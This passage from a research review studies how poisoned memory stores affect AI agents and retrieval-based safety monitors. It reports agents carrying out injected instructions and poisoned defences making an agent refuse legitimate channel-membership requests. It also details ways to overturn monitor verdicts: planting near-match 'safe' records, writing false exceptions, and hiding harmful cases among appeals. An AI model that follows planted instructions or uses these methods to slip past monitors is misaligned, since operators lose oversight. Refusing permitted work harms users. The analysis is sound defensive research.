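In *PoisonedRAG*, by contrast, retrieving more texts made the attack less successful, because Zou and colleagues' planted texts already filled the top five places and any further text was clean. In the re-test, legitimate records usually ranked above planted ones, so a longer list included planted records that a shorter one would have left out. An operator therefore can't rely on a larger k alone as a safeguard.

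The re-test is good evidence that a few relevant records can weaken this attack, but it covers only one pair of patients and a tiny memory. It also retrieves records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, whereas most monitors compare embeddings. Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack, but that doesn't follow if nearly all of those records concern other matters, because only records similar to the target case can take a planted record's place. The low success rates in the re-test are also not a general upper limit, since Sharma saw a query-only attack succeed 65.3% of the time on an undefended agent with a different set of enterprise tasks.

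Planted records can be retrieved far more often than their share of the memory would suggest. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested a data-analysis agent whose memory held 100 sound records and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. The bad records described common tasks and were labeled as safe practice. For each of 12 ordinary requests, the system combined the three best matches by wording with the three best by embedding. It retrieved 48 records in all, 23 of which (47.9%) were bad. Random retrieval would have produced about four bad records.

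Srivastava and He wrote both the planted records and the test requests by hand, which probably helped the two match. The 47.9% is only a retrieval rate. They say the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't say how often.

### Where the chain breaks in different memories

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured the steps separately on five memory systems for agents. In each run, the agent works through a series of tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, and reads one planted instruction during the first. The benchmark then checks whether the instruction entered memory, whether later tasks retrieved it and whether the agent carried it out. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna when the planted text was not specially tuned:

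| Memory system | Entered memory (share of runs) | Retrieved (share of later tasks) | Followed, if retrieved | Carried out (share of later tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% |

Here the multiplication works in every row. For A-MEM, for example, 0.898 × 0.234 gives 0.210. The calculation omits the first column because the retrieval rate covers all later tasks, including those in runs where nothing entered memory.

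Mem0 and Graphiti have almost the same final rates, but for different reasons. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and the planted instruction was often lost at that step. Graphiti stored the instruction nearly every time, but its search returns short statements about how things are related, and these often left the instruction out. An operator would therefore need different remedies for the two.

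Yang and colleagues then had another model revise the planted text after trial runs. For Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the rate at which it followed the retrieved text rose much more, from 23.6% to 64.1%. The instruction then took effect in 46.3% of later tasks. An experiment may therefore find a low rate of following only because the attacker put little effort into the planted text.

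Legitimate history also had a strong effect in a harder series of tasks spanning several domains. Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, and the planted instruction took effect in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks. For A-MEM and Memora, retrieval fell by more than 30 percentage points compared with the same tasks without the conversations, while the rate of following hardly changed, so the legitimate records were displacing the planted one at retrieval. However, Memora's 5.3% of tasks was spread across 45.2% of the runs, and the share of runs matters more if an attacker needs a monitor to fail only once.

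If the agent carries out a planted instruction and stores a record of doing so, later searches may retrieve the new record as well as the original. In the untuned A-MEM runs, about 40% of the tasks that retrieved planted content got at least some of it from such later records. The three-step product describes one record and one case, so it understates the effect of an attack on a monitor that stores its own verdicts.

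### The margin of a vote

Suppose a monitor consults the 16 nearest records, as CaseLaw does, and decides by vote, with 11 records labelled "unsafe" and 5 labelled "safe". Leaving similarity thresholds aside for now, suppose an attacker inserts m "safe" records that are closer to the case than any of the others. Only 16 records can vote, so each new one pushes out the farthest of the original records. In the worst case, every record pushed out is "unsafe", which leaves 11 − m votes for "unsafe" and 5 + m for "safe".

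The verdict stays "unsafe" as long as

11 − m > 5 + m, or m < 3.

If the vote starts at 11 to 5 against "safe", two planted records can't change the result, since at worst they make it 9 to 7. Three can produce an 8–8 tie, which CaseLaw's tie-break would settle in favour of the planted records if they closely match the case. Four can win 9 to 7. The guarantee covers the worst case. Many attacks would need more records, because the farthest records may be "safe" ones, and the first few insertions would then only replace one "safe" vote with another, leaving the count at 11 to 5.

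With a votes for the winning label and b for the other, the verdict is certain to survive as long as m is less than (a − b) / 2. For 16 neighbours:

| Votes before the attack | Inserted records that can't change the verdict |
|---|---|
| 16 to 0 | up to 7 |
| 13 to 3 | up to 4 |
| 11 to 5 | up to 2 |
| 9 to 7 | none |

The same limits apply to someone who relabels or deletes records. Relabelling an "unsafe" neighbour as "safe" moves one vote from "unsafe" to "safe". Deleting an "unsafe" neighbour lets in the seventeenth-nearest record, which may be "safe". *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that a vote among nearest neighbours provides provable protection of this kind without any added defence.

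The size of the store does not affect how many planted records it takes to change a verdict. Three records can overturn the same 11–5 vote in a store of 40,000, where they make up 0.0075% of the total, or in a store of 40 million. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) uses this to shorten the search for a poisoned verdict. To check whether n bad records could have changed a vote among K neighbours, it is enough to examine the K + n nearest records. For two suspect records and 16 neighbours, that means examining 18 records.

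So an attacker needs enough records similar to one kind of case, and these may be only a tiny share of the store. A larger store helps the defender only if the extra records are also similar to that kind of case, because they can then widen the margin of a vote or outrank a planted record that is a poor match. This is the most likely reason legitimate history protected some of the agents above and not others. Borderline cases remain the easiest targets because their votes were already close.

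Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical records can repeat one honest labelling error and "overwhelm a vote" without covering anything new. Twelve copies of a mistaken judgment would outvote four correct records, just as twelve planted records would.

### What thresholds change

With thresholds like CaseLaw's, the margin must count only the neighbours that are eligible to vote. Suppose only 7 of the 11 "unsafe" neighbours and 4 of the 5 "safe" ones qualify. The verdict is then guaranteed to survive only one inserted record instead of two, because two could displace qualifying "unsafe" neighbours and turn 7–4 into 5–6. If the two displaced neighbours had not qualified, the vote would be 7–6. Thresholds can also widen a margin when they exclude mostly "safe" neighbours.

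The planted record must also meet its own similarity threshold before it can vote. Before admitting a case from the training set, Lu and colleagues try different thresholds for it on a separate set of labelled posts and choose one that balances catching violations against flagging safe posts. A harmful post falsely labelled "safe" would reduce the number of violations caught if it voted on many posts, so this procedure should give it a high threshold. It would then affect only near copies of itself. This limits how many verdicts one bad record can change, but gives little protection when the attacker knows a particular post in advance and can copy it closely.

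Thresholds also make a verdict easier to change where the store has few relevant records. Suppose one planted "safe" record matches a new kind of harmful post that CaseLaw would otherwise refer to a human moderator. Because no other record meets the threshold, the planted record alone decides the verdict, and the post never reaches the moderator. Using 16 neighbours therefore doesn't protect against new kinds of abuse, which are the cases operators most need to add to the store quickly.

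### From agents to monitors

The retrieval findings carry over best, because monitors use the same kind of search. Retrieval may even be easier to exploit in a monitor than in a question-answering system, where the attacker has to guess how a stranger will word a question. An attacker trying to get a harmful request past a monitor usually writes that request, and can make it resemble a record planted earlier. *AgentPoison* requires a trigger phrase in the request, which is a much less serious limitation when the attacker writes the request. It remains a serious one when the aim is to get harmless requests blocked, because other people write those.

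A monitor that condenses each case before searching, as CaseLaw does, might remove a trigger phrase. Evidence from agents supports this only weakly. When Chen, Xiang and colleagues had a model rephrase the trigger, its retrieval rate on the driving agent fell from 80% to 66%.

The rates at which agents follow planted instructions don't carry over to a monitor that votes. The agents in *MemoryDojo* ignored most of the untuned instructions they retrieved, since a language model can judge that an instruction doesn't fit the task, while a vote counts every eligible record in full. However, one retrieved record can be enough to mislead an agent, but it won't change the outcome of a vote with a comfortable margin.

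Monitors that read their records fall in between. Because Class-RAG retrieves safe and unsafe examples separately, a planted "safe" record can displace other safe examples but never the unsafe ones. The model's training may also help it resist a false "safe" label, but neither protection has a fixed margin that an operator could calculate in advance.

A monitor can also limit what a retrieved record can do. The guard in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) checks a research agent's work at several stages and begins each check by looking up similar cases it has already judged. If a match was high-risk or the earlier judgment had low confidence, the guard switches to a more cautious mode and reasons for longer. Under this rule, a planted "safe" record can't directly make the guard more lenient than its standard mode, but it could still keep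 the guard from switching to the cautious mode by displacing a high-risk record that would have triggered the switch.

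## What has corrupting the store done to monitors in experiments?

Researchers have corrupted the stores of Class-RAG, Membrane and SED, three defences that learn from examples. In each case the corruption caused far more false blocks than missed harm. This pattern may not hold generally, because each system tended towards blocking for reasons specific to it, and none of the experiments used an attacker who adapted fully to the defence.

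### Every label reversed

The oldest experiment is the label swap described earlier. In 2024, Chen, Shen and colleagues reversed every label in Class-RAG's store and removed the explanations. The store held 7,050 example prompts, 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe.

| True label | Test prompts | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 3 | 8,145 |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 0 | 1,115 |

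The verdict changed from correct to wrong on 8,142 of the 8,184 safe prompts, the 99.49% mentioned earlier. It stayed correct on 39 and was wrong both before and after the swap on the other three.

Class-RAG retrieves two safe and two unsafe examples, so after the swap the model should have received the same four examples with their labels exchanged. A harmless prompt would have come with two close matches marked "unsafe" and two looser matches marked "safe". Without the explanations, nothing in the records contradicted the false labels.

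No realistic attacker could falsify every label, as this experiment did. They would need permission to edit all 7,050 records, and the operator would notice almost at once because the monitor would refuse nearly every harmless prompt. A real attacker would change a few records, and the correct ones around them would still influence the monitor. Because no correct labels remained here, the experiment gives an upper bound on what false labels alone can do to this monitor on this kind of prompt.

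The upper limit is more reliable for false blocks than for missed harm, because the label swap didn't test the persuasive explanations that someone writing new records can add to support a false "safe" label. The 12% rate of missed harm would also probably be higher on unfamiliar kinds of abuse.

Chen, Shen and colleagues ran the swap to test how well the model follows its examples, and they regard the lower figure as a shortcoming. The model follows unsafe examples well but "struggles with safe examples", which they hope to improve. If it followed safe examples better, operators could more easily correct false blocks by adding them. But the model would also lose some of the resistance that limited missed harm when the labels were false.

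### How Membrane uses paired records

Choi and colleagues published a guard called Membrane in June 2026. Each of its records pairs conditions for blocking a request with conditions for allowing it, because a guard whose store contains only attacks tends to treat any harmless request that resembles one as suspicious.

In one of their examples, a user claiming to be an anti-poaching researcher asked where traffickers sell elephant ivory undetected. The matching harmless request asked where visitors can legally photograph elephants. The guard accepted the user's claim and let the ivory question through. After a check identified the mistake, the system wrote a record with grounds for blocking requests that use a research pretext to get practical details of a crime. The record also allows questions about watching elephants legally.

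The system files this record under "persuasion", the strategy behind the attack, instead of under wildlife crime. Another record in the same category came from a request to send a student an abusive email, supposedly as part of a security simulation. Organising records by strategy lets one lesson apply to many topics. A bad lesson may therefore spread further than it would if it were filed under a single topic, although Choi and colleagues didn't measure that separately.

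When a new prompt arrives, the search finds 15 candidate records. A language model then filters them for relevance, marking each one "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply", and normally discards the last group. The guard, a second call to a language model, reads the prompt with the remaining records and decides whether to block the prompt. If the filter rejects every candidate, the guard still receives the two closest records, so the filter can't always keep out an irrelevant or planted record.

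### Poisoning Membrane

For the poisoning tests, Choi and colleagues built a clean store from 80 harmful prompts and 80 harmless counterparts, then added bad records at rates of 10% and 20%. Some bad records described harmless requests as unsafe so that the monitor would block them, while others described harmful requests as safe so that it would miss them.

The researchers tried two ways of corrupting Membrane's store. In the first, the attacker controlled the feedback that Membrane learns from but could not see its workings, so every bad lesson had to pass through the normal learning pipeline. The researchers suppressed the usual guard during this stage, which helped the attacker. In the second, the attacker knew the exact format of a record and wrote directly to the store.

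| Aim of the bad records | Route | Rate | Missed harm | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks | None (clean) | – | – | 10.8% |
| False blocks | Learning pipeline | 10% | – | 10.8% |
| False blocks | Learning pipeline | 20% | – | 15.4% |
| False blocks | Direct writing | 10% | – | 22.1% |
| False blocks | Direct writing | 20% | – | 32.1% |
| Missed harm | None (clean) | – | 2.1% | 5.0% |
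| Missed harm | Learning pipeline | 10% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Missed harm | Learning pipeline | 20% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Missed harm | Direct writing | 10% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Missed harm | Direct writing | 20% | 2.1% | 7.5% |

The two aims have different clean baselines for false blocks, 10.8% and 5.0%, so each result has to be compared with its own baseline. In the worst case, false blocks rose from 10.8% to 32.1%. That required direct write access, and giving unvetted records less weight eliminated the increase. At the same 20% rate, bad feedback sent through the learning pipeline added 4.6 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for direct writing. Having a model turn the feedback into a record seems to have weakened the attack.

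Missed harm never exceeded 2.5%, but the small differences in that column mean very little. All the percentages in the table are consistent with tests of 240 prompts each. If each test did use 240 prompts, the rise from 2.1% to 2.5% is one more missed harmful prompt, and the fall from 2.1% to 1.2% is two fewer.

The records intended to cause missed harm may instead have caused some false blocks. At the 20% rate through the learning pipeline, the false-block rate rose from 5.0% to 9.2%, about ten extra prompts out of 240. Some of that increase could be chance, especially since false blocks fell slightly at the 10% rate. If the increase is real, it may be because even a record written to justify permission describes an attack, which could make the guard more likely to block.

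Choi and colleagues found that retrieval rates for the planted records ranged from 2.3% to 9.2%, and that the relevance filter removed roughly a third to two-fifths of the planted records that were retrieved. They describe the retrieval rate as a share of the bundles of records prepared for the guard, but it is more likely a share of all retrieved records, because planted records that reached only 9.2% of prompts could not have raised false blocks by 21 points. Each prompt comes with several records, so a small share of the records can affect many prompts.

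These averages could also hide the effect of a more focused attack. As the arithmetic of retrieval showed, an attacker gains most by concentrating records around one kind of case. A complete failure on a rare type of harmful prompt would barely change the average over 240 mixed prompts. The clean missed-harm rate was also only 2.1%, well below Membrane's 9.1% average in the main study across seven settings of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The poisoning test therefore probably contained fewer borderline cases, which are the easiest to change from one verdict to the other.

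### How SED learns from attacks

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, SED, that adds the rules it has learned to the instructions of the agent it protects. Before the agent starts a task, SED retrieves up to three relevant rules and any broader rules directly above them. The agent reads these rules and decides for itself whether to go ahead, with no separate guard to approve each request.

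When the agent finishes, a judge model reads the whole session. If the judge finds harm, it identifies what went wrong and which part of the session shows it. Another model call turns this diagnosis into one or more rules, each stating when it applies, what signs to look for and how to respond. SED stores the rules in a tree, with general rules above specific ones, and merges new rules with old ones where they overlap. It discards sessions the judge considers harmless, so nearly all the rules it learns call for caution.

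With a clean store and DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, SED reduced successful prompt injections on AgentDojo from 49.0% to 0.42%, while success on ordinary tasks stayed at 89.69%. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a message. SED was also effective against attackers who kept rewriting their prompts in response to refusals. One such method succeeded on 50% of harmful requests without a defence and on 7.8% with SED.

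The learned rules made the agent somewhat worse at harmless tasks even without an attack on the learning process. Le and colleagues took 14 rules learned from 11 harmful sessions and gave them to the agent for a separate set of harmless tasks. Refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the overall score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. They warn that a growing memory "could accumulate over-restrictive rules". Two months later, another team showed how to cause a severe case of this with one attack.

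### One genuine attack, one rule that was too broad

Noor and Jiang tested SED on AgentDojo tasks set in a simulated Slack workspace. They planted an instruction in content the agent would read. The instruction was to add an outsider to a private channel, which the user had never asked for. The agent obeyed, and SED's judge correctly labelled the session harmful.

SED often learned that all membership changes were dangerous, when it should have learned only to ignore requests for them that came from untrusted content. This rule could later lead the agent to refuse when an authorised user asked it to invite a colleague.

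The main experiment compared a clean SED with a poisoned one over ten repetitions, each with five legitimate membership tasks and four unrelated ones. Both versions had learned from one ordinary injection, and the poisoned one had also learned from the attack, so the comparison separates the attack's effect from that of having any rules at all. The agent completed all 50 membership tasks with the clean SED but only 18 with the poisoned one, which led to at least one refusal in every repetition. It still completed all of the unrelated tasks.

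A second batch of ten poisoned repetitions had a success rate of 52%, compared with 36% in the first. The confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but every repetition in both batches scored below the clean result. More poisoned sessions did not make the rule broader. In a longer test, success recovered to roughly 60–65% as harmless sessions accumulated, but the rule stayed in memory and kept interfering with requests to add many people at once.

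SED also continued to block the original injection, which failed in all 60 attempts after poisoning. It had succeeded in all six attempts without SED's memory. The 60 attempts repeated the attack that SED had just learned from, which a general rule against membership changes would block, so they offer little evidence about whether SED became weaker against other attacks. Even for this attack, no successes in 60 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

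The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction, because otherwise there is no harmful session for SED to learn from. Nemotron, the agent in the main experiment, followed it in 15 of 16 screening tests, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 13 of 16. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never followed it in 16 tests, nor did DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a separate screening of 16 tests on banking tasks. GPT-OSS-120B also developed over-restrictive rules after poisoning, but less consistently.

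Newer agents may not be safe from this route in general. When Le and colleagues tested an undefended Kimi K3 on another platform, 26% to 41% of hidden instructions succeeded, depending on the type of work. An attacker might start the same learning process with an injection that works on the chosen agent. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED's rules, retrieval, organisation or judging, and all failed.

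### Why the corruption led mainly to false blocks

SED's result is partly due to what it stores. It learns only from attacks, so it gains reasons to refuse requests and hardly any to allow them. The experiment therefore can't show that false permissions would have been ineffective if SED had accepted them. Class-RAG and Membrane test the difference better because both store examples or conditions for safe requests as well as unsafe ones.

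Chen, Shen and colleagues attribute the Class-RAG result to the underlying model's safety training, which false "safe" labels had to overcome. This explanation fits the experiment well, but nobody tested it by repeating the swap with a model that lacked safety training.

Safety training explains less about Membrane, whose guard had no strong tendency to refuse on its own. In a separate test without records, the guard missed 52.8% of harmful prompts and falsely blocked only 4.3% of harmless ones, averaged over seven HarmBench settings. Adding the full memory system cut the miss rate to 11.2%, so much of the protection came from the records. Direct poisoning added bad records but left the good ones in place, which probably kept the miss rate low. An attacker who could delete the good records might push the miss rate much closer to 52.8%.

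Choi and colleagues offer a different explanation for Membrane, which is that the guard reads the records only as context, so a false record can't determine the verdict. That would limit the damage in general, but it doesn't by itself explain the difference between the two kinds of error, because false warnings were also only context and still tripled the rate of false blocks. The explanation works only if the guard gives more weight to warnings than to reassurances.

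When Membrane protects an agent, a record may include an explicit exception for a safe action. The guard is instructed to return "safe" if a request clearly matches the exception, even when other details look dangerous. An attacker who wanted the guard to miss harmful requests would therefore have good reason to plant a false exception. The poisoning tests used HarmBench's chat requests, for which records normally have no such exception. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model an attacker who knows the guard's instructions and targets the conditions for allowing a request.

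The way evidence combines may be a better explanation for both Membrane and SED. A harmful prompt can match several good records that favour blocking it, and a false permission has to outweigh them all. A harmless prompt often has fewer records in its favour, so one false warning may be enough to block it. Similarly, an agent reading SED's rules may refuse a task if any one of them seems to forbid it. This is an inference from the designs, and testing it would require varying the number of good records on each side.

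There is also some evidence that models apply cautious rules too widely. Noor and Jiang saw the agent refuse legitimate requests even when the learned rule contained the correct exception for them. In those cases, the agent refused because the request looked too much like the original attack.

### How far the pattern holds

The attack success rate counts a refusal as a failed attack, so it can favour a less useful system that refuses more often. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives an example from a question-answering system for building rules. With all its defences active, the attack success rate was zero, but the system answered only 20% of queries and got 16.7% right. With a defence that worked only on retrieval, the attack success rate was 2.3%, and the system answered every query and got 85.7% of the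 poisoned cases right.

Tests of monitors have the same problem, because a general shift towards blocking lowers missed harm even if the monitor has also learned to allow one new type of attack. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test the targeted attack on its own and compare monitors at the same false-block rate. The existing experiments don't do this fully. For example, SED's 0 out of 60 comes from a defence that was refusing many legitimate actions of the same type.

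*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is a clear exception to the pattern, but it tested a different kind of monitor. Corrupting 1% of the data used to retrain a safety classifier made it wrongly block up to 100% of targeted harmless prompts and miss up to 96% of harmful ones. That classifier keeps what it learns in its weights and does not retrieve records when it judges, so its failures can't show what a poisoned store would do. They do show that a model built for safety can learn to miss harm as well as to overblock.

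There appears to be no published poisoning test of a monitor that decides by vote, such as CaseLaw. A vote has no safety training that could make it discount a "safe" label more than an "unsafe" one. If the margin and the eligible neighbours are the same, overturning either verdict takes the same number of planted records. Uneven thresholds or an uneven mix of labels could make one type of error more likely, but which one would depend on the store. The results from Class-RAG, Membrane and SED are therefore a poor basis for assuming that a voting monitor will err on the side of caution.

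Even for monitors that read their records, the evidence covers few systems and mostly small models. Class-RAG used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and Membrane's guard used Qwen3-8B, which is the same size. SED's main poisoning experiment used one agent model and five membership tasks. A stronger model might recognise false warnings more often, or it might follow detailed false permissions more faithfully. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

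Current evidence suggests that if someone adds false records to a store without removing the good ones, a language model that reads them is more likely to start refusing harmless requests than to start allowing harmful ones. This is less certain when the attacker can delete records, write explicit exceptions or design records around the model's instructions. For monitors that take a vote among the records, operators have only calculations to rely on, not experimental results.

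### How false blocks can make a system less safe

A monitor that blocks too much can be unsafe as well as inconvenient, because people may weaken it or stop using it. Huang and colleagues note that a classifier with many false alarms can't be used in practice, and that its operator may have to adjust the threshold so that it catches fewer attacks. An attacker who causes false blocks could therefore indirectly lead the monitor to miss more harm.

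Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful. At Membrane's clean false-block rate of 10.8%, a monitor would block about 1,080 harmless actions. At the poisoned rate of 32.1%, it would block about 3,200. Reviewers would have to search through these blocks to find at most ten harmful actions. If the operator switched the monitor off, all ten would go through, even though the poisoning hadn't trained the monitor to allow them. The traffic figures are invented, and none of the experiments tested how operators respond, but operators would face considerable pressure to loosen such a monitor.

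Refusals can also be the attacker's aim. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated attacks that use specially written prompts or poisoned training data to trigger a safeguard's false alarms and deny service to legitimate users. A competitor might want a monitor to block questions about one company, while an intruder in a workplace system might want its agent to refuse requests from the security team. In SED's case, the affected tasks included adding people to channels, which a team may need to do quickly during an incident.

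A narrow attack is harder to spot. SED still completed every unrelated task, so an operator watching its general performance could easily have missed the problem with membership changes. Huang and colleagues similarly say that the more specific the target of an attack on a classifier, the less likely the provider is to notice.

Attackers may also be able to corrupt the store through appeals against false blocks. An attacker could first provoke a wave of false blocks, then hide a few harmful cases among the genuine appeals. An operator overwhelmed by complaints might approve the appeals quickly and add the results as "allow" records, which the attacker needs in order to cause missed harm. Nobody has tested this combined attack on a monitor, but it would require only that the operator check appeals less carefully than the original blocks.

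## How do verdicts shift as a store grows without any attacker?

A growing store makes a monitor more accurate as long as the new labels are right and the new records cover something the old ones didn't. Class-RAG, for example, improved greatly on unfamiliar image prompts after Meta's researchers added 1,691 examples. Chen, Shen and colleagues also tried smaller additions. They tested each store on the plain prompts and on eight disguised versions, with typos, split words and similar tricks, then averaged the scores:

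| Examples added | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The score is again the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the monitor blocks. The curve plots precision against recall at every probability threshold an operator could set for blocking, so a higher score means the monitor is better at ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones.

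Since the score covers all thresholds, it can't show what happens at the one an operator uses. If every probability rose slightly, the ranking and the score would stay the same, but the monitor would block more. The experiment therefore shows that a larger store helped Class-RAG tell safe from unsafe, but it doesn't rule out a shift towards one kind of error.

The first 212 examples produced 60% of the gain. Chen, Shen and colleagues had grouped similar prompts and kept one from the centre of each group, so even a small addition covered many kinds of prompt. They took the labels from existing datasets. A store that fills up with whatever the monitor handles will instead contain many near-repeats, and its labels may be the monitor's own verdicts.

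### Storing everything, or only what was right

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, ran three agents through long series of tasks and varied what each one added to its memory. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another plans a self-driving car's path, and the third detects network intrusions by sorting traffic into 33 kinds of attack and one harmless category. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and retrieved similar past tasks before each new one.

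Each agent started with 100 or 180 records. The researchers left that store fixed, added every completed task, added only tasks that a language model approved, or added only tasks that matched the answer key. The last rule simulated a careful human reviewer.

| What the agent stored | Health records: accuracy | Driving: success rate | Intrusion detection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
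| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only what matched the answer key | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

By the end, the driving agent that stored everything had 2,125 records and did worse than the one that still had its original 180. The agent that kept only good results had 1,178 records and did much better than either. In practice, many monitors would have to use a language model to decide which records to keep. This kind of filtering helped a lot with health records, but the driving agent that used it did worse than the one with the original 180 records.

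Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a tendency they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. A larger store contains more close matches, so the agent copies more, including the mistakes. If it then stores its own copy of a mistake, it can retrieve both the original and the copy on the next similar task.

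A rerun of the driving tests isolated the effect of copied errors by using the same retrieved examples but replacing the stored outputs with correct ones. The agent fell further behind this error-free version both when it stored everything and when a language model was the filter. With strict selection, the agent started behind, caught up, and was slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks. The argument also doesn't depend on the initial records being correct. Adding noise to the initial driving records and then leaving the store fixed lowered performance within 500 tasks.

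The intrusion detector is the closest of the three to a safety monitor because its output is a category. The choice of rule mattered least there. On 1,200 test cases, storing everything produced three fewer correct answers than the fixed store, and even strict selection produced only 37 more, which could partly be luck. The detector may have got little help from its examples, in which case bad ones could do little harm. A run with no memory would test that. Either way, the large losses in driving and health records don't carry over directly to a monitor that only has to choose a label.

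### A monitor that learns from itself

An invented example shows how quickly such errors could build up. Suppose a monitor errs in 5% of cases when it judges alone. With a store, it copies the label of a similar past case 80% of the time and judges alone the other 20%. If every stored label is correct, only its own judgments can be wrong, so it errs in 0.20 × 5% = 1% of cases.

Now the operator replaces the store with the monitor's latest verdicts, 1% of which are wrong. The monitor still makes its own 1% of errors, and it also copies 0.80 × 1% = 0.8% from the store, for a total of 1.8%. The next replacement gives 1% + 0.80 × 1.8% = 2.4%. In general,

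next error rate = (1 − w) × b + w × (error rate in the store),

where b is the error rate of the monitor judging alone and w is the weight it gives to the store. Starting from a clean store, the rate in round n is b × (1 − wⁿ).

| Round | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (clean store) | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 4.9% |

The rate rises towards 5% but never passes it. In this model, a monitor that learns only from itself gradually loses all the benefit of the clean store but ends up no worse than it would be without one. No single round adds a full percentage point, so an operator comparing each month with the last could easily miss the change.

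Real monitors take a vote among several similar records rather than copying one. If each of five neighbours has an independent 10% chance of a wrong label, a majority will be wrong only about 0.9% of the time, so voting can correct scattered errors. But a monitor tends to make the same mistake on similar cases, so its errors will often cluster in the store. If 60% of the records around some type of case are wrong, a majority of five randomly drawn neighbours will be wrong 68% of the time. A voting monitor could then look accurate overall while its verdicts on that type of case get steadily worse.

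### Appeals fix one kind of mistake

People correct some of the stored errors, but they find false alarms more often than misses. A user whose harmless request was blocked knows about it and may appeal. When a monitor lets something harmful through, there may be nobody with a reason to report it.

Suppose the monitor above starts out with equal rates for the two errors, 5% of harmless cases blocked and 5% of harmful cases missed when it judges alone. Appeals correct 80% of the false blocks before anyone reuses them as records, and audits correct 10% of the missed harms. For simplicity, suppose too that harmless cases retrieve only records of harmless cases, and harmful cases only records of harmful ones. If c is the share of stored errors that people correct, the rate e stops changing when

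e = (1 − w) × b + w × (1 − c) × e,

which gives

e = (1 − w) × b / (1 − w × (1 − c)).

For false blocks, this is 1% / (1 − 0.80 × 0.20) = 1% / 0.84, or about 1.2%. For missed harm, it is 1% / (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) = 1% / 0.28, or about 3.6%.

The monitor now misses harm at three times the rate at which it blocks harmless cases, so it has become relatively permissive without anyone deciding that it should. Both error rates are below 5%, so the store still helps somewhat, and a report of overall accuracy would look fine. With thorough audits and no appeals process, the monitor would become relatively strict by the same arithmetic.

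Computer security has a good real-world parallel. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for spotting suspicious activity in computer logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, a maintainer can add an exception so that it ignores, say, a particular backup program. Over 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed, 86% ended up narrower than they started.

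Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Maintainers were no more likely to revisit an exception if the rule was the only one covering a particular attack technique. They suggest exceptions persist because someone has to add one when false alarms flood in, but no one is responsible for removing it, which requires working out why it was there. Some of these exceptions are also easy to exploit. A program with no special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the values that name a file path just by choosing the right filename.

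The study counts changes to rules, not attacks that got through, and most of the exceptions were probably sensible when they were written. Still, it is the best available evidence that corrections prompted by complaints accumulate in one direction. The problem could be worse in a store of examples, because an exception in a log rule covers only what it matches, while an "allow" record can influence the verdict on anything similar.

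*MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark that deliberately gives AI agents misleading memories, reports a comparable effect from biased feedback. Over three rounds with biased user feedback, the average rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%. Without the feedback, it was 75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%, with no clear trend. These results show biased feedback making a bad store worse, but they don't show drift from a clean start because the memories were already contaminated.

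### Correct labels can still mislead

A store can shift a monitor's verdicts even if every label in it is right, partly because of the mix of labels. Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent learns from its own use only by saving suspected jailbreaks, so every example it adds this way is a reason for suspicion.

Language models also tend to favour whichever label is most common among the examples they read, which researchers call majority-label bias. *BiasICL* (2025) measured this bias in models that judge medical images. With the number of examples held constant, the rate at which the models diagnosed malignant skin lesions rose almost linearly with the share of malignant examples. Models can also favour the labels that come last, a recency bias described in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025), so a monitor that lists its newest records at the end might accidentally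 give them extra weight.

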